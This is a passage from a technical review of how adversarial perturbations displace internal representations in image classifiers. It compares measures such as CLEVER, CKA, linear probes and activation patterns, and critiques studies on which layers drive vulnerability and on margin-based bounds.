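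CLEVER is a cheaper method based on sampling. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it to estimate how large a change must be before any attack can succeed. Let g be the lead of the predicted class's score over a chosen rival's. CLEVER picks 1,024 random points within a set distance R of the image, calculates the length of g's gradient at each, and keeps the largest. It does this 500 times, which takes 512,000 gradients in all. It then fits a curve that statisticians use for the maxima of quantities with an upper limit, the reverse Weibull distribution. The upper end of the fitted curve serves as the estimate L of the steepest slope. The score is

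CLEVER = g(x) ÷ L, or R if that is smaller

For one CIFAR-10 network, the average CLEVER score was 0.072, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average length of 0.195. These results are compatible, because the true minimum length can lie anywhere between them. But the CLEVER score is not a guaranteed lower limit, because it sometimes exceeded the length of a successful attack. This happened for 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, depending on how the target class was chosen, and for at most 4% on two other ImageNet networks.

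Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which CLEVER fails. He put a staircase function in front of a network that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. This hardly affects the network's predictions, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then gives the network a high robustness score, however vulnerable it is. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with very narrow ramps. CLEVER still fails because random points almost never land on the ramps.

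Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replaced such steps with a differentiable approximation when calculating gradients, and applied the new version to a 121-layer ImageNet network. This solves the problem if the user knows which step to replace. Goodfellow had also warned that ordinary rounding errors can hide gradients without any visible sign.

CLEVER concerns the class scores, but sampling has the same weakness in hidden layers, because random samples are likely to miss the rare directions an attacker looks for. If random changes move a representation only slightly, that is weak evidence that no small change can move it far.

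### Comparing an image with ordinary data

Displacement and gain require the original image. Someone checking a suspicious picture doesn't have it, but can compare the picture with the training data. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find the training images whose representations are nearest to the new image's at each layer, and look up their labels. The image's *nonconformity* is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, whose label differs from the predicted one. Its *credibility* is the share of a separate set of correctly labelled images whose nonconformity is at least as high. Suppose the network labels a picture "dog", and 28 of its 40 neighbours, ten from each of four layers, are dogs. The nonconformity is 12. If 3% of the separate images have a nonconformity of 12 or more, the credibility is 3%.

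Unlike displacement, this measure shows whether a representation has moved into another class's region, and in which layer. But it ignores how far away the neighbours are, so an image can be far from all the training data and still have neighbours that share one label. An attack that moves a representation deep into the wrong class's region can also produce neighbours that all share the wrong label. In Yun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the method ranked a PGD-attacked image as more suspicious than an ordinary one only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. On ImageNet, it did so 78% of the time.

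Wójcik and colleagues used autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a smaller vector and then reconstruct it, to measure how far representations lie from those of ordinary images. They trained one autoencoder on ordinary images' representations at each of several layers. A large reconstruction error suggests that a representation lies outside the region ordinary images occupy, while the length of the compressed vector indicates where it lies within that region. As attacks grew stronger, the reconstruction error usually changed more noticeably than the vector's length. The two quantities have different units, so this comparison depends on how much each varies among ordinary images.

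For a related detector, Yun and colleagues trained small networks on ordinary images to reconstruct the earlier layers' representations from the last layer's. A large error means that these representations are not related in the way they are for ordinary images. With either method, an unusual but unaltered image can also cause a large error.

### Similarity scores for whole datasets

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares two sets of representations and gives a single score for a whole set of images. Let each row of X be a layer's representation of one original image, and let the same row of Y be its representation of the altered version. After subtracting the average from each column, the usual linear version of CKA is

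CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where each ‖·‖ is a Frobenius norm. The score measures whether images that resemble each other in one set of representations also do so in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the pattern of similarities is identical. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used it to compare original and PGD-attacked images at every layer. CKA can also compare layers with different numbers of units, which displacement cannot do.

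Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares only how the images' representations are arranged relative to one another, so it can miss large movements. If an attack added the same long vector to every representation, subtracting the averages would remove it and CKA would be 1, its maximum. CKA would also be 1 if an attack turned every representation h into −h, which could give every image the wrong label in a network with two classes. Real attacks are unlikely to be so uniform, but CKA still ignores any part of the shift that is the same for every image.

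CKA can also miss small but important movements. Cianfarani and colleagues mention earlier work in which CKA barely changed when researchers deleted parts of a representation that mattered for accuracy. They say this doesn't affect their own use of the measure. But an attack may move a representation only slightly, in a direction that strongly affects the network's output, so a CKA near 1 in an early layer does not prove that the attack had no important effect there.

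### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts an image's class from the representation h at a single layer. Its class scores are Bh + c. Researchers train the matrix B and the vector c on ordinary images, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and then test the probe on attacked images. If a probe at the fifth layer still predicts the correct class and a probe at the ninth does not, the attack has disturbed the class information somewhere between those layers, at least in the form that a linear classifier can use.

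Probes respond to movement that matters for telling classes apart, which is their main advantage over distance measures. However, a probe can fail either because the representation moved far or because it was already close to the probe's decision boundary. A probe may also rely on information that the later layers do not use, so its failure does not show that the network failed for the same reason.

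A second probe, trained on attacked images, can test whether the class information has disappeared or only changed form. But most attacks use the correct label to choose the change, so the change itself can reveal the label. The second probe may then learn to recognise the attacks used on each class instead of what remains of the original object.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

*On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) writes a ReLU network's activation pattern as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each hidden unit. Inputs that share a pattern form a *linear region*, in which the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. A region ends where the input to some unit's ReLU reaches zero. A first-layer unit's boundary is flat and runs through the entire input space, while a deeper unit's boundary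 can bend where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

The *Hamming distance* between two patterns is the number of units that are on in one and off in the other. The following tiny network has one input, x, and three units:

- A = ReLU(x)
- B = ReLU(x − 1)
- C = ReLU(A − 2B − 0.5)

As x rises from −1 to 2, the pattern changes four times.

| Range of x | Pattern (A, B, C) | Hamming distance from the start |
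|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| above 1.5 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

The input moves steadily away from its starting point, but the Hamming distance falls at the end because C switches off again. Lewandowski and colleagues call this effect folding and prove that it requires at least two hidden layers.

Hamming distance can therefore differ from the number of regions crossed. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) describes it as the smallest number of regions that a path between two inputs must cross, but in the example above, every path from −1 to 2 crosses four boundaries and the Hamming distance is only two. Hamming distance can also exceed the number of regions crossed because, as Lewandowski and colleagues point out, neighbouring regions in deeper networks can differ in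 more than one unit.

Researchers count the crossings along a path by comparing the patterns at closely spaced points and adding up the switches. If the points are too far apart, this method misses narrow regions. Many recent networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU and so have no exact regions, but researchers can still record whether each unit's total is above or below zero.

The number of switches is a poor measure of their effect on the answer. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) proves that switching one unit changes the region's matrix by a rank-one matrix, which responds to changes in only one input direction and moves the output along only one line. The paper is right that a small Hamming distance implies low-dimensional differences, but its conclusion that they are also subtle doesn't follow, because a rank-one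 matrix can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose the margin is 1 and an attack switches on 1,000 last-layer units. Each unit's total ends up 0.01 above zero, and each affects the margin through a weight of magnitude 0.01. Even if all their effects add up, these units reduce the margin by 0.1. In another network, the attack switches on a single unit, whose total reaches 0.5 and whose weight has magnitude 4. That unit reduces the margin by 2, which is enough to change the label. An attack may also succeed without switching any units, because a linear function can have a steep slope.

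In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured activation patterns and Jacobians in thousands of fully connected networks. They tested whether less sensitive networks generalise better, meaning that their accuracy drops less from training images to new ones. The Frobenius norm of the class probabilities' Jacobian tracked this drop on every dataset they tried. The number of region crossings did not track it across networks of different sizes, mainly because larger networks have more units that can switch.

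Novak and colleagues also moved an input along an ellipse through three handwritten digits from the training set. Both measures were much lower near the digits than between them, so a network's sensitivity at random points poorly predicts its sensitivity near real images. But the study did not test attacks, and some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Softmax can explain this, since its probabilities change little with the input when a network is confident, whether it is right or wrong.

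### The rescaling problem

Two networks can give identical answers to every input and still have very different internal displacements. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 makes its representation, and any displacement in it, ten times larger, because ReLU(10z) equals 10 × ReLU(z). Dividing the next layer's weights by 10 then keeps the network's answers the same.

In one example, a unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of −1 feeds an output with a weight of 3 and a bias of 0.5. An attack raises the input from 1 to 1.1.

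| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | ReLU(2x − 1) | ReLU(20x − 10) |
| Hidden value before and after the attack | 1 and 1.2 | 10 and 12 |
| Displacement at the hidden unit | 0.2 | 2 |
| Output | 3h + 0.5 | 0.3h + 0.5 |
| Output before and after the attack | 3.5 and 4.1 | 3.5 and 4.1 |
| Gain of the first and second layer | 2 and 3 | 20 and 0.3 |

In the rescaled network, the first layer's displacement is much larger than before, but the output moves exactly as far. The absolute size of a hidden displacement is therefore no evidence that adversarial examples arise from large internal changes. It is also a poor target for a defence, because training that penalises the displacement at one layer can reduce it by shrinking that layer's values and enlarging the next layer's weights, which leaves the network just as vulnerable.

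Relative measures solve the problem as long as the whole layer changes by the same factor. But one can also rescale a single unit and adjust the next layer's weights to keep the network's outputs the same. Suppose an attack moves a two-unit representation from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1), a relative displacement of 14%. Multiplying the first unit by 10 in this way raises the displacement to 20%, while multiplying the second unit by 10 instead lowers it to 2%.

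| Measure | Unaffected by rescaling a whole layer? | Unaffected by rescaling single units? |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement, with or without dividing by dimension | No | No |
| Gain between consecutive layers | No | No |
| Relative displacement | Yes | No |
| Cosine distance | Yes | No |
| Displacement divided by that of noise at the same layer | Yes | No |
| Labels of the nearest training images | Yes | No |
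| CKA | Yes | No |
| Linear probe, retrained without a penalty on its weights | Yes | Yes |
| Activation pattern | Yes | Yes |
| Jacobian of the class scores, CLEVER | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can remove both kinds of rescaling by dividing each unit's change by that unit's standard deviation over ordinary images. But this exaggerates changes in units that hardly vary and may not matter. Many networks contain normalisation layers that standardise their values, but these layers usually then multiply each value by a learned factor, which can be rescaled in the same way.

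### Choosing a fair comparison

Judging whether an attack's displacement is unusual requires a harmless change to compare it with. The simplest is random noise that matches the attack in both common measures of size, the largest change to any single value and the Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 has the same limit per value but a typical length of only 1.0. Noise that randomly adds or subtracts exactly 8/255 matches the attack in both measures, except where a value would go below black or above white.

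Comparing an attack with random noise is a lenient test, even when the noise is well matched, because a random direction rarely coincides with one that the network magnifies. Harmless image changes, such as cropping or mirroring, are a stricter test because they have a structure that the network has learned to process. But they usually change the pixels far more than an attack does. A mirrored picture may displace a representation further than an attack simply because the input changed more, so a study that reports only displacement may understate how unusual the attack is. The mirrored picture may also have a lower gain (displacement per unit of input change), because networks tend to respond less, per unit, to large changes than to tiny ones in a harmful direction. Reporting only gain may therefore make the attack look more unusual than it is.

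What counts as an unusually large internal change also depends on which harmless changes are used for comparison. For each pair of consecutive layers, Yun and colleagues set the limit for a normal gain at the average plus three standard deviations over crops, mirrored images and random noise. In a separate test, they combined the largest gain with a measure of how stable the output is, and set a threshold that should flag 5% of harmless changes. A threshold set using only noise wrongly flagged 66% of crops and 54% of mirrored images. One set using all three kinds of change flagged between 4% and 6% of each. A comparison set with several kinds of change can still fail to cover others. Their full detector, with a threshold set on unaltered images, flagged 79% of pixelated ones.

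Testing whether large internal changes cause adversarial errors requires unsuccessful attacks as a control, but detection studies often leave them out. Wójcik and colleagues, for example, compared successful attacks with original and noisy images that the network had labelled correctly. That comparison is reasonable for testing a detector, but the two groups differ both in whether someone attacked the image and in whether the label is wrong. A wrong label requires some change in the last layers, so a difference there is expected. If unsuccessful attacks of the same type and size move representations just as far, displacement alone cannot explain the errors.

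Images that withstand an attack may have started with larger margins, so comparing them with images that don't should control for margin. Another approach is to make two altered copies of the same image, one that lowers the correct class's score and one that raises it. Both changes follow the network's gradients, but only the first should cause an error. If both move the representation equally far, the direction of the movement matters more than the distance.

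The measured displacement also depends on when the attack stops. PGD normally keeps raising the loss up to the permitted limit, even after the label has changed. If a change of 2/255 is enough to alter the label and the network is nearly linear, continuing to 8/255 moves the representation about four times as far as was needed to alter the label. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for a small change that is just enough to alter the label. This may partly explain why Yun and colleagues found an abnormal gain in 76% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, compared with 99.9% of PGD attacks. To see how displacement develops, Wójcik and colleagues increased the strength of several attacks from zero to twice the usual limit. The displacement at the moment the label changes is the most relevant measurement for judging whether large displacement causes the error.

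## Where in the network the change appears

The change an attack makes to the input might grow a little at every layer, or it might stay small through most of the network and then grow sharply in one or two places. Researchers have looked for these places in several ways, and their answers range from the first layer to the last. These answers are partly compatible, because the change can grow at one depth and class information can be lost at another.

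### A few large shifts

Yun and colleagues proposed that the displacement an attack causes grows mainly at a few steps between layers, which they call the "A Few Large Shifts" assumption. They tested it on 12 combinations of dataset and network, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The networks were two VGGs, which are plain chains of layers, and two ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input.

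The researchers divided each network into seven or eight steps, from the pixels to the class scores, and compared the gain at each step with a limit set using crops, mirrored images and random noise. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, which could change any pixel value by at most 8/255. Averaged over the 12 combinations, 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly changed images had an abnormal gain. An attacked image's largest gain made up, on average, 70% of the sum of its gains.

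| Dataset and networks | Attacked images with an abnormal gain | Largest gain as a share of the sum | Where the largest gain occurred most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | 97.5% and 89.8% | 90% and 76% | Last hidden layer to class scores |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 and VGG-13 | 95.8% and 96.8% | 67% and 63% | Last hidden layer to class scores |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | 83.5% and 84.1% | 60% and 51% | Third to fourth group of blocks |
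| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 and VGG-13 | 82.3% and 83.9% | 80% and 78% | Fourth to fifth group of layers |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | 84.6% and 86.2% | 76% and 71% | Third to fourth group of blocks |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 and VGG-13 | 84.1% and 81.6% | 53% and 78% | Pixels to first group of layers |

The largest gain usually came late, but for the VGG networks on ImageNet it came at the very first step.

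Part of this pattern may come from the formula, because the calculated gain rises when a layer has fewer values than the one before. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 turns 512 values into one score per class. If this layer kept a change the same length, the calculated gain would be about 51 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 0.5 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The last step could therefore show a large gain on CIFAR-10 without stretching the change. The count of abnormal gains is not distorted, because the limit at each step includes the same factor, but Yun and colleagues located the largest gain without adjusting for the limits.

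The 70% figure also partly reflects the formula, since squaring the distances exaggerates the largest gain. Suppose that every layer has the same number of values, and that one of eight steps triples the length of a change while the other seven leave it the same. The squared gains are one 9 and seven 1s, so the largest makes up 56% of the sum. Without squaring, it would make up 30%. The published summary gives this share only for attacks, so it does not show that harmless changes grow more evenly.

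Nearly all PGD attacks and 94% of FGSM attacks produced an abnormal gain, but about 24% of the images attacked with Carlini-Wagner and 20% of those attacked with AutoAttack showed none. Many of these exceptions may not be successful attacks, so they may not show that attacks often succeed without unusual growth. The percentages cover every image the attacks returned, which may include images that the network had mislabelled from the start. The standard AutoAttack program skips such images, and Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest successful change, should leave them almost untouched, so they would show no abnormal gain. For each of the four ImageNet networks, the attack that produced abnormal gains least often did so on 68% to 73% of images, which is close to the share of unaltered images that these networks usually classify correctly.

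### How much depends on the harmless reference

Cropping or mirroring an image changes its pixels much more than an attack does. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a squared change per value of about 0.001. If mirroring changes a typical value by 0.25, its squared change is about 0.06. If both then produce a squared displacement of 1 per value in some late layer, they have moved the representation equally far, but the attack's change has grown about a thousandfold and the mirroring's only sixteenfold. A change that starts large also has less room to grow, because it can hardly move the representation further than an unrelated picture would.

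We should therefore expect some growth in any attack that starts with a tiny change and ends by changing the class scores as much as a different picture would. That growth need not be concentrated at one step, because eight steps that each multiply the change by about 2.4 would also produce a thousandfold growth, and none of them would have to look abnormal. The frequency of abnormal single steps is thus more informative than the overall growth.

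Random noise is the fairest of the three references in terms of starting size, because it can start at the same size as an attack. When Yun and colleagues set the threshold using only crops, the score that combines the largest gain with output stability flagged 96% of attacked images. It flagged 98% using only mirrored images and 80% using only noise. The large starting size of crops and mirrored images therefore probably explains some of the contrast. Most attacks also stand out from noise, although that test is lenient.

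Yun and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can evade detection. Their detector uses reconstruction errors and the stability of the output instead of the gain. In an adaptive attack, they searched for input changes that both raised the classification loss and lowered the detector's score. They used a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and set the detector to flag 5% of ordinary images. Of the images the network had originally classified correctly, 77% to 79% ended up both mislabelled and undetected.

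The attacker's aims of raising the loss and lowering the reconstruction score conflict. In 99.8% of 1,000 successful PGD attacks, the directions that served these aims pointed partly against each other. Most attacks still achieved both. This suggests that errors do not require a conspicuous internal jump, although the evidence is indirect because the detector doesn't measure gain. Yun and colleagues describe their assumption as empirical and dependent on the setting.

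### The class stays readable until the last layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, used linear probes to study at what depth a representation stops looking like the original class, which distances do not show. Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict the class from a single layer. The study took a 152-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on CIFAR-10, and then trained a probe at each of many depths. The attacks targeted the network's final answer, aiming for a chosen wrong class each time, with input changes limited to 8/255.

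The probes became more accurate from layer to layer on ordinary images. They were only slightly less accurate on attacked images, except in the very last layers. The probability they gave to the attacker's chosen class also rose only in those last layers. If an attack made the network label a dog as a car, a probe could still read "dog" from most of the network's layers.

In another experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered the pixels to make a probe at one depth fail, then measured the accuracy of the probes at all the other depths. The attacked probe's accuracy fell to zero, while the other probes were affected mainly in nearby layers, whether the attack targeted an early, middle or late layer.

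This independence between layers is strong evidence against the simple view that every early disturbance grows as it passes through the network. If that were true, a change that ruined the reading at layer 10 should also ruin the final answer, but in this network it usually did not. Whether an early change grows into an error therefore depends on how strongly the later layers respond to its direction.

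*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a workshop paper with the same kind of experiment, concludes that deep networks have more robust internal representations than people had thought. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the probe results justify. An attacker who only wants to change the final answer has no reason to disturb the early probes, so their accuracy under such an attack does not measure their robustness. When the attack targeted an early probe, that probe failed completely. An attacker can also target several depths at once, and a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan built on the independence of layers later failed against stronger attacks.

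### How a late jump can follow an intact class

Yun and colleagues' results and Fort and Lakshminarayanan's can both be true, because a change can lie in a direction that the next layer magnifies without hurting a probe's performance.

Suppose a layer represents an image with two numbers, u and v. For a typical dog, u is 3 and v is 0.05, and for a typical cat they are −3 and −0.05. A probe that adds the two numbers gives the dog a score of 3.05, and a positive score means "dog". The next layer calculates u + 20v instead, which for the dog is 3 + 1 = 4. A network could reasonably learn this weighting, because v helps to tell dogs from cats.

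Now an attack lowers v by 0.25, to −0.2, and leaves u alone.

| | Before the attack | After the attack | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation (u, v) | (3, 0.05) | (3, −0.2) | 0.25 |
| Probe, u + v | 3.05 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| Next layer, u + 20v | 4 | −1 | 5 |

The probe still outputs "dog" with almost the same score, but the next layer's output has changed sign. The displacement has grown from 0.25 to 5, a gain of 20, or 400 with squared distances. Measuring gain would show a large jump at this step, even though a probe would show an undisturbed representation just before it.

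A probe can also give the right answer after the representation has moved very far. In the example, this would have happened if the attack had added 50 to a third number that the probe ignored. Probe accuracy and displacement can therefore begin to change at quite different depths.

The two sets of results agree fairly well on CIFAR-10. The probes fail only near the output, and the largest gain usually occurs at the last step, although the small number of class scores inflates that gain. The results agree less well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the largest gain often occurs earlier and the probe experiments give no comparison.

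### Retraining parts of a network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, found that making the last layers more robust is not enough, even if the answer changes only near the output. They trained VGG networks and ResNets either in the ordinary way or adversarially, and split each network into six modules. They then reset the weights in some modules and retrained those modules with the other method, while keeping the rest fixed. They attacked the whole resulting network with 200 steps of PGD.

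On CIFAR-10, robustness depended on the early modules. Adversarially training only the late modules did not make a network robust. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network in the ordinary way removed its robustness but had little effect on its accuracy on unaltered images. When Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the experiment on a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer contributed the largest improvement, and the improvements levelled off after the first seven layers.

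The early modules mattered less for larger images. In a ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the middle modules also mattered a great deal. The authors suggest that this is partly because most of the network's weights are in its later modules. The evidence for a weak first layer therefore comes mainly from small images.

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, independently ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, moving the dividing point through the network layer by layer. They measured loss under attack because robust accuracy is often zero for both networks being compared and so can't distinguish them. In their ResNet, PGD produced an average loss of 38.1 after ordinary training and 1.6 after adversarial training. Networks with adversarially trained first layers and ordinary training in the rest had losses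 between these two values.

| Main convolutional layers kept from adversarial training | Loss under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 38.1 |
| First 5 of 17 | 19.8 |
| First 9 of 17 | 10.7 |
| First 13 of 17 | 6.8 |
| All 17, with only the final layer retrained | 2.3 |
| Whole network | 1.6 |

The first five layers account for about half of the total reduction. But a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. Bakiskan and colleagues found that adversarial training of the first quarter of the ResNet only made its wrong answers less confident, without raising its robust accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel call adversarial training of the early layers sufficient for robustness, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The difference may be partly because they count seven layers of their ResNet-18 as early, well over a quarter of the network.

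Bakiskan and colleagues also measured how far an attack moved each layer's representation, relative to the representation's length. In ordinary networks, this relative displacement grew strongly through the layers, while adversarial training kept it much lower. Much of the gap between the two kinds of network appeared in the early layers, and it widened more slowly after that. These results support the claim that small input changes move internal representations far. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between neighbouring layers may be due to chance.

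They argue that the early layers matter because the change grows as it passes through the network, and unless these layers weaken it, it becomes too large for later layers to handle. Their evidence comes from networks whose early layers were trained ordinarily and then fixed, while the remaining layers were trained adversarially. Once the fixed layers reached roughly the middle of the network, adversarial training failed completely, and the network guessed at random. This fits their explanation, but training would also fail if the fixed layers gave the attacker many useful directions and the remaining layers were too few to ignore them all, so the experiment doesn't show whether the length or the direction of the displacement caused the failure.

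These findings are compatible with the probe results because the attacks in the two kinds of experiment target different late layers. In the probe experiments, the late layers stayed the same, and the attack exploited the particular directions they responded to. After researchers retrain the late layers, they construct a new attack, which can exploit whatever directions the retrained layers use. The early layers of an ordinary network seem to pass on many directions that an attacker can use. Any one attack uses only some of them, and its effect on the class may not show until the late layers.

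Siddiqui and Breuel also found direct signs of an early change. They took activation vectors from original and attacked images at four depths of a ResNet-50 and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The two distributions already differed clearly at the first depth and hardly overlapped at the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, the distributions matched closely, although such networks are still vulnerable to attack. t-SNE distorts distances, so these maps show that the representations differ, but not how far apart they are.

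### Swapping single channels

Retraining a network makes it hard to tell what an attack did in the original one. In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) kept the weights fixed and changed the representation instead. A convolutional layer's output consists of channels, each of which records where one learned pattern appears in the image. Coppola and Lee ran a network on an original image and on its attacked version. They then replaced a few channels of the original's first-layer output with the same channels from the attacked version, and ran the rest of the network on the result.

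Their CIFAR-10 network, a 20-layer ResNet, has 16 channels in its first layer. They attacked it with a self-adjusting version of PGD at a limit of 8/255, using only images it had classified correctly. Replacing a single channel lowered the accuracy by at most 19 percentage points. Replacing the worst set of three channels lowered it by 98 points, but most of the other 559 sets of three had little effect.

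The change was more concentrated in some networks than in others. In a larger network trained on ten ImageNet classes, replacing four of 32 channels was enough to lower accuracy by more than 50 points. In a small network that told handwritten 3s from 7s, Coppola and Lee had to replace nearly half of the 16 channels to cause serious errors.

This is better evidence about causes than a correlation between displacement and errors, because it shows that the disturbance in a few first-layer channels is enough to produce the wrong label, even if the rest of that layer is unchanged from the original image. It does not show that the size of the disturbance is responsible. To test that, one could replace the same channels with versions that random noise had displaced equally far.

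For two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump (which uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients), Coppola and Lee had to replace almost all the channels before accuracy dropped as severely. They conclude that different attacks affect the internal representations in very different ways. But the sets of channels that changed the class scores most were largely the same for all three attacks.

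A simpler explanation is that the attacks differ in how far they go beyond the decision boundary. Suppose an image has a margin of 10 and three channels carry 40% of an attack's effect. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes might reduce the margin by 10.1. The three channels alone would then reduce it by about 4, and the label would stay correct. PGD keeps going and might reduce the margin by 50. The same three channels would then reduce it by 20, twice what is needed. If the channels' effects roughly add up, as this example assumes, the success of three channels under PGD partly reflects the strength of the attack and overstates how localised the minimum necessary change is.

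Coppola and Lee also looked for a property that the vulnerable channels share. Each channel has its own grid of weights, called a kernel, and channels whose kernels had larger weights tended to have more effect. Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights magnify the attack more. That cannot be the whole explanation for networks that standardise each channel after the convolution, as ResNets normally do, because rescaling a kernel in such a network need not change what the later layers receive. Larger weights may instead be a sign of something else about the channels, such as how strongly the rest of the network depends on them.

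### Judging a layer without the layers after it

The results of probes, retraining and channel swaps depend partly on what comes after the layer being tested, so a layer can look vulnerable only because a particular probe or the later layers use its output badly. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, avoided this problem by calculating a limit on the accuracy of any classifier that receives the layer's output.

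Their method searches for collisions, in which an attacker slightly alters two pictures from different classes, such as a dog and a cat, so that a layer produces exactly the same output for both. No classifier that sees only this output can label both altered pictures correctly. The method defines the distance between two pictures as the smallest change that produces a collision. If many pairs collide within the permitted limit, the best possible robust accuracy is low, whatever the later layers do. Applying the method to the first layer, then to the first two layers together, and so on, shows where the best possible accuracy drops.

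Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out a weakness in this approach. Some layers are injective, meaning they never produce the same output for two different inputs. An injective layer can cause a collision only if the attacker makes the two pictures identical. The method therefore counts such a layer as perfectly robust, even if it magnifies a meaningless direction a thousandfold and shrinks the useful ones, because a later layer could in principle undo those changes.

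As a result, the method attributes the vulnerability only to layers that reduce the number of values, where different inputs have to share outputs. In convolutional networks, the intermediate layers usually have many more values than the input. For example, the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Coppola and Lee studied turns 3,072 values into 16,384. The method doesn't show how much each such layer contributes to the vulnerability.

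Wang and Cullina solve this with a random projection, which multiplies the layer's output by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. This list loses some information, so collisions become possible again, and they occur sooner if the layer has stretched the wrong directions.

Suppose an input has two numbers, a and b. The class depends only on a, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and b is 0 for both. One layer passes both numbers on unchanged, while another multiplies b by 100. Both layers are injective. With either layer, a classifier that uses only a remains correct until the attacker changes a by 1, so the original method rates the layers equally.

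Now add a projection that reduces the output to one number by weighting its two values by 0.6 and 0.8.

| | Unchanged layer | Layer that multiplies b by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected output | 0.6a + 0.8b | 0.6a + 80b |
| Value for a dog and for a cat | 0.6 and −0.6 | 0.6 and −0.6 |
| Most that a change of size δ to each input number can shift it | 1.4δ | 80.6δ |
| Change at which the dog and the cat collide | 0.43 | 0.007 |

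For the layer that stretches b, a change about 58 times smaller now causes the collision, so the method distinguishes the two layers. It detects growth relative to the separation between the classes. Rescaling a whole layer, for example by multiplying both a and b by 100, would not change its rating, because the distance between the dog and the cat would grow along with the attack.

However, a random projection is not a realistic substitute for the later layers. Training can make these layers insensitive to b, in which case the stretching does no harm, or it can make them rely on the direction that an attacker can change most easily. A poor rating means that a layer makes robust classification harder for the layers after it, but whether the network makes errors depends on how those layers use the output.

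## How much internal change it takes to alter the label

How far an internal representation must move to change the label depends on the margin, so a displacement that leaves the label unchanged in one network can change it in another.

### The margin rule

Let g be the predicted class's score minus the score of one rival class. The label can change to that rival only if g falls to zero or below. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. An input change r then lowers g by at most L times the length of r, so

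g(x + r) ≥ g(x) − L × ‖r‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖r‖ is less than g(x) ÷ L. If the same L holds for every rival, the runner-up has the least ground to make up. So no change shorter than

margin ÷ L

can alter the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, this distance is exact, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, because a change of that length straight towards the boundary reaches it. For a deep network, the distance is only a guaranteed minimum.

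Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a version of the rule that treats the last layer separately. That layer calculates each class's score by multiplying the last hidden representation h by a weight vector, w for the winner and w′ for the rival. When h moves to h′, the winner's lead changes by (w − w′)·(h′ − h). The label therefore cannot change to that rival unless the displacement in the last hidden layer is at least

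lead ÷ ‖w − w′‖

If the lead is 10 and the difference between the weight vectors, w − w′, has length 2, the representation has to move at least 5 to erase the lead. But moving it 500 at right angles to w − w′ doesn't change the lead. An error therefore requires a minimum displacement, but even a much larger one doesn't guarantee an error, because the direction also matters.

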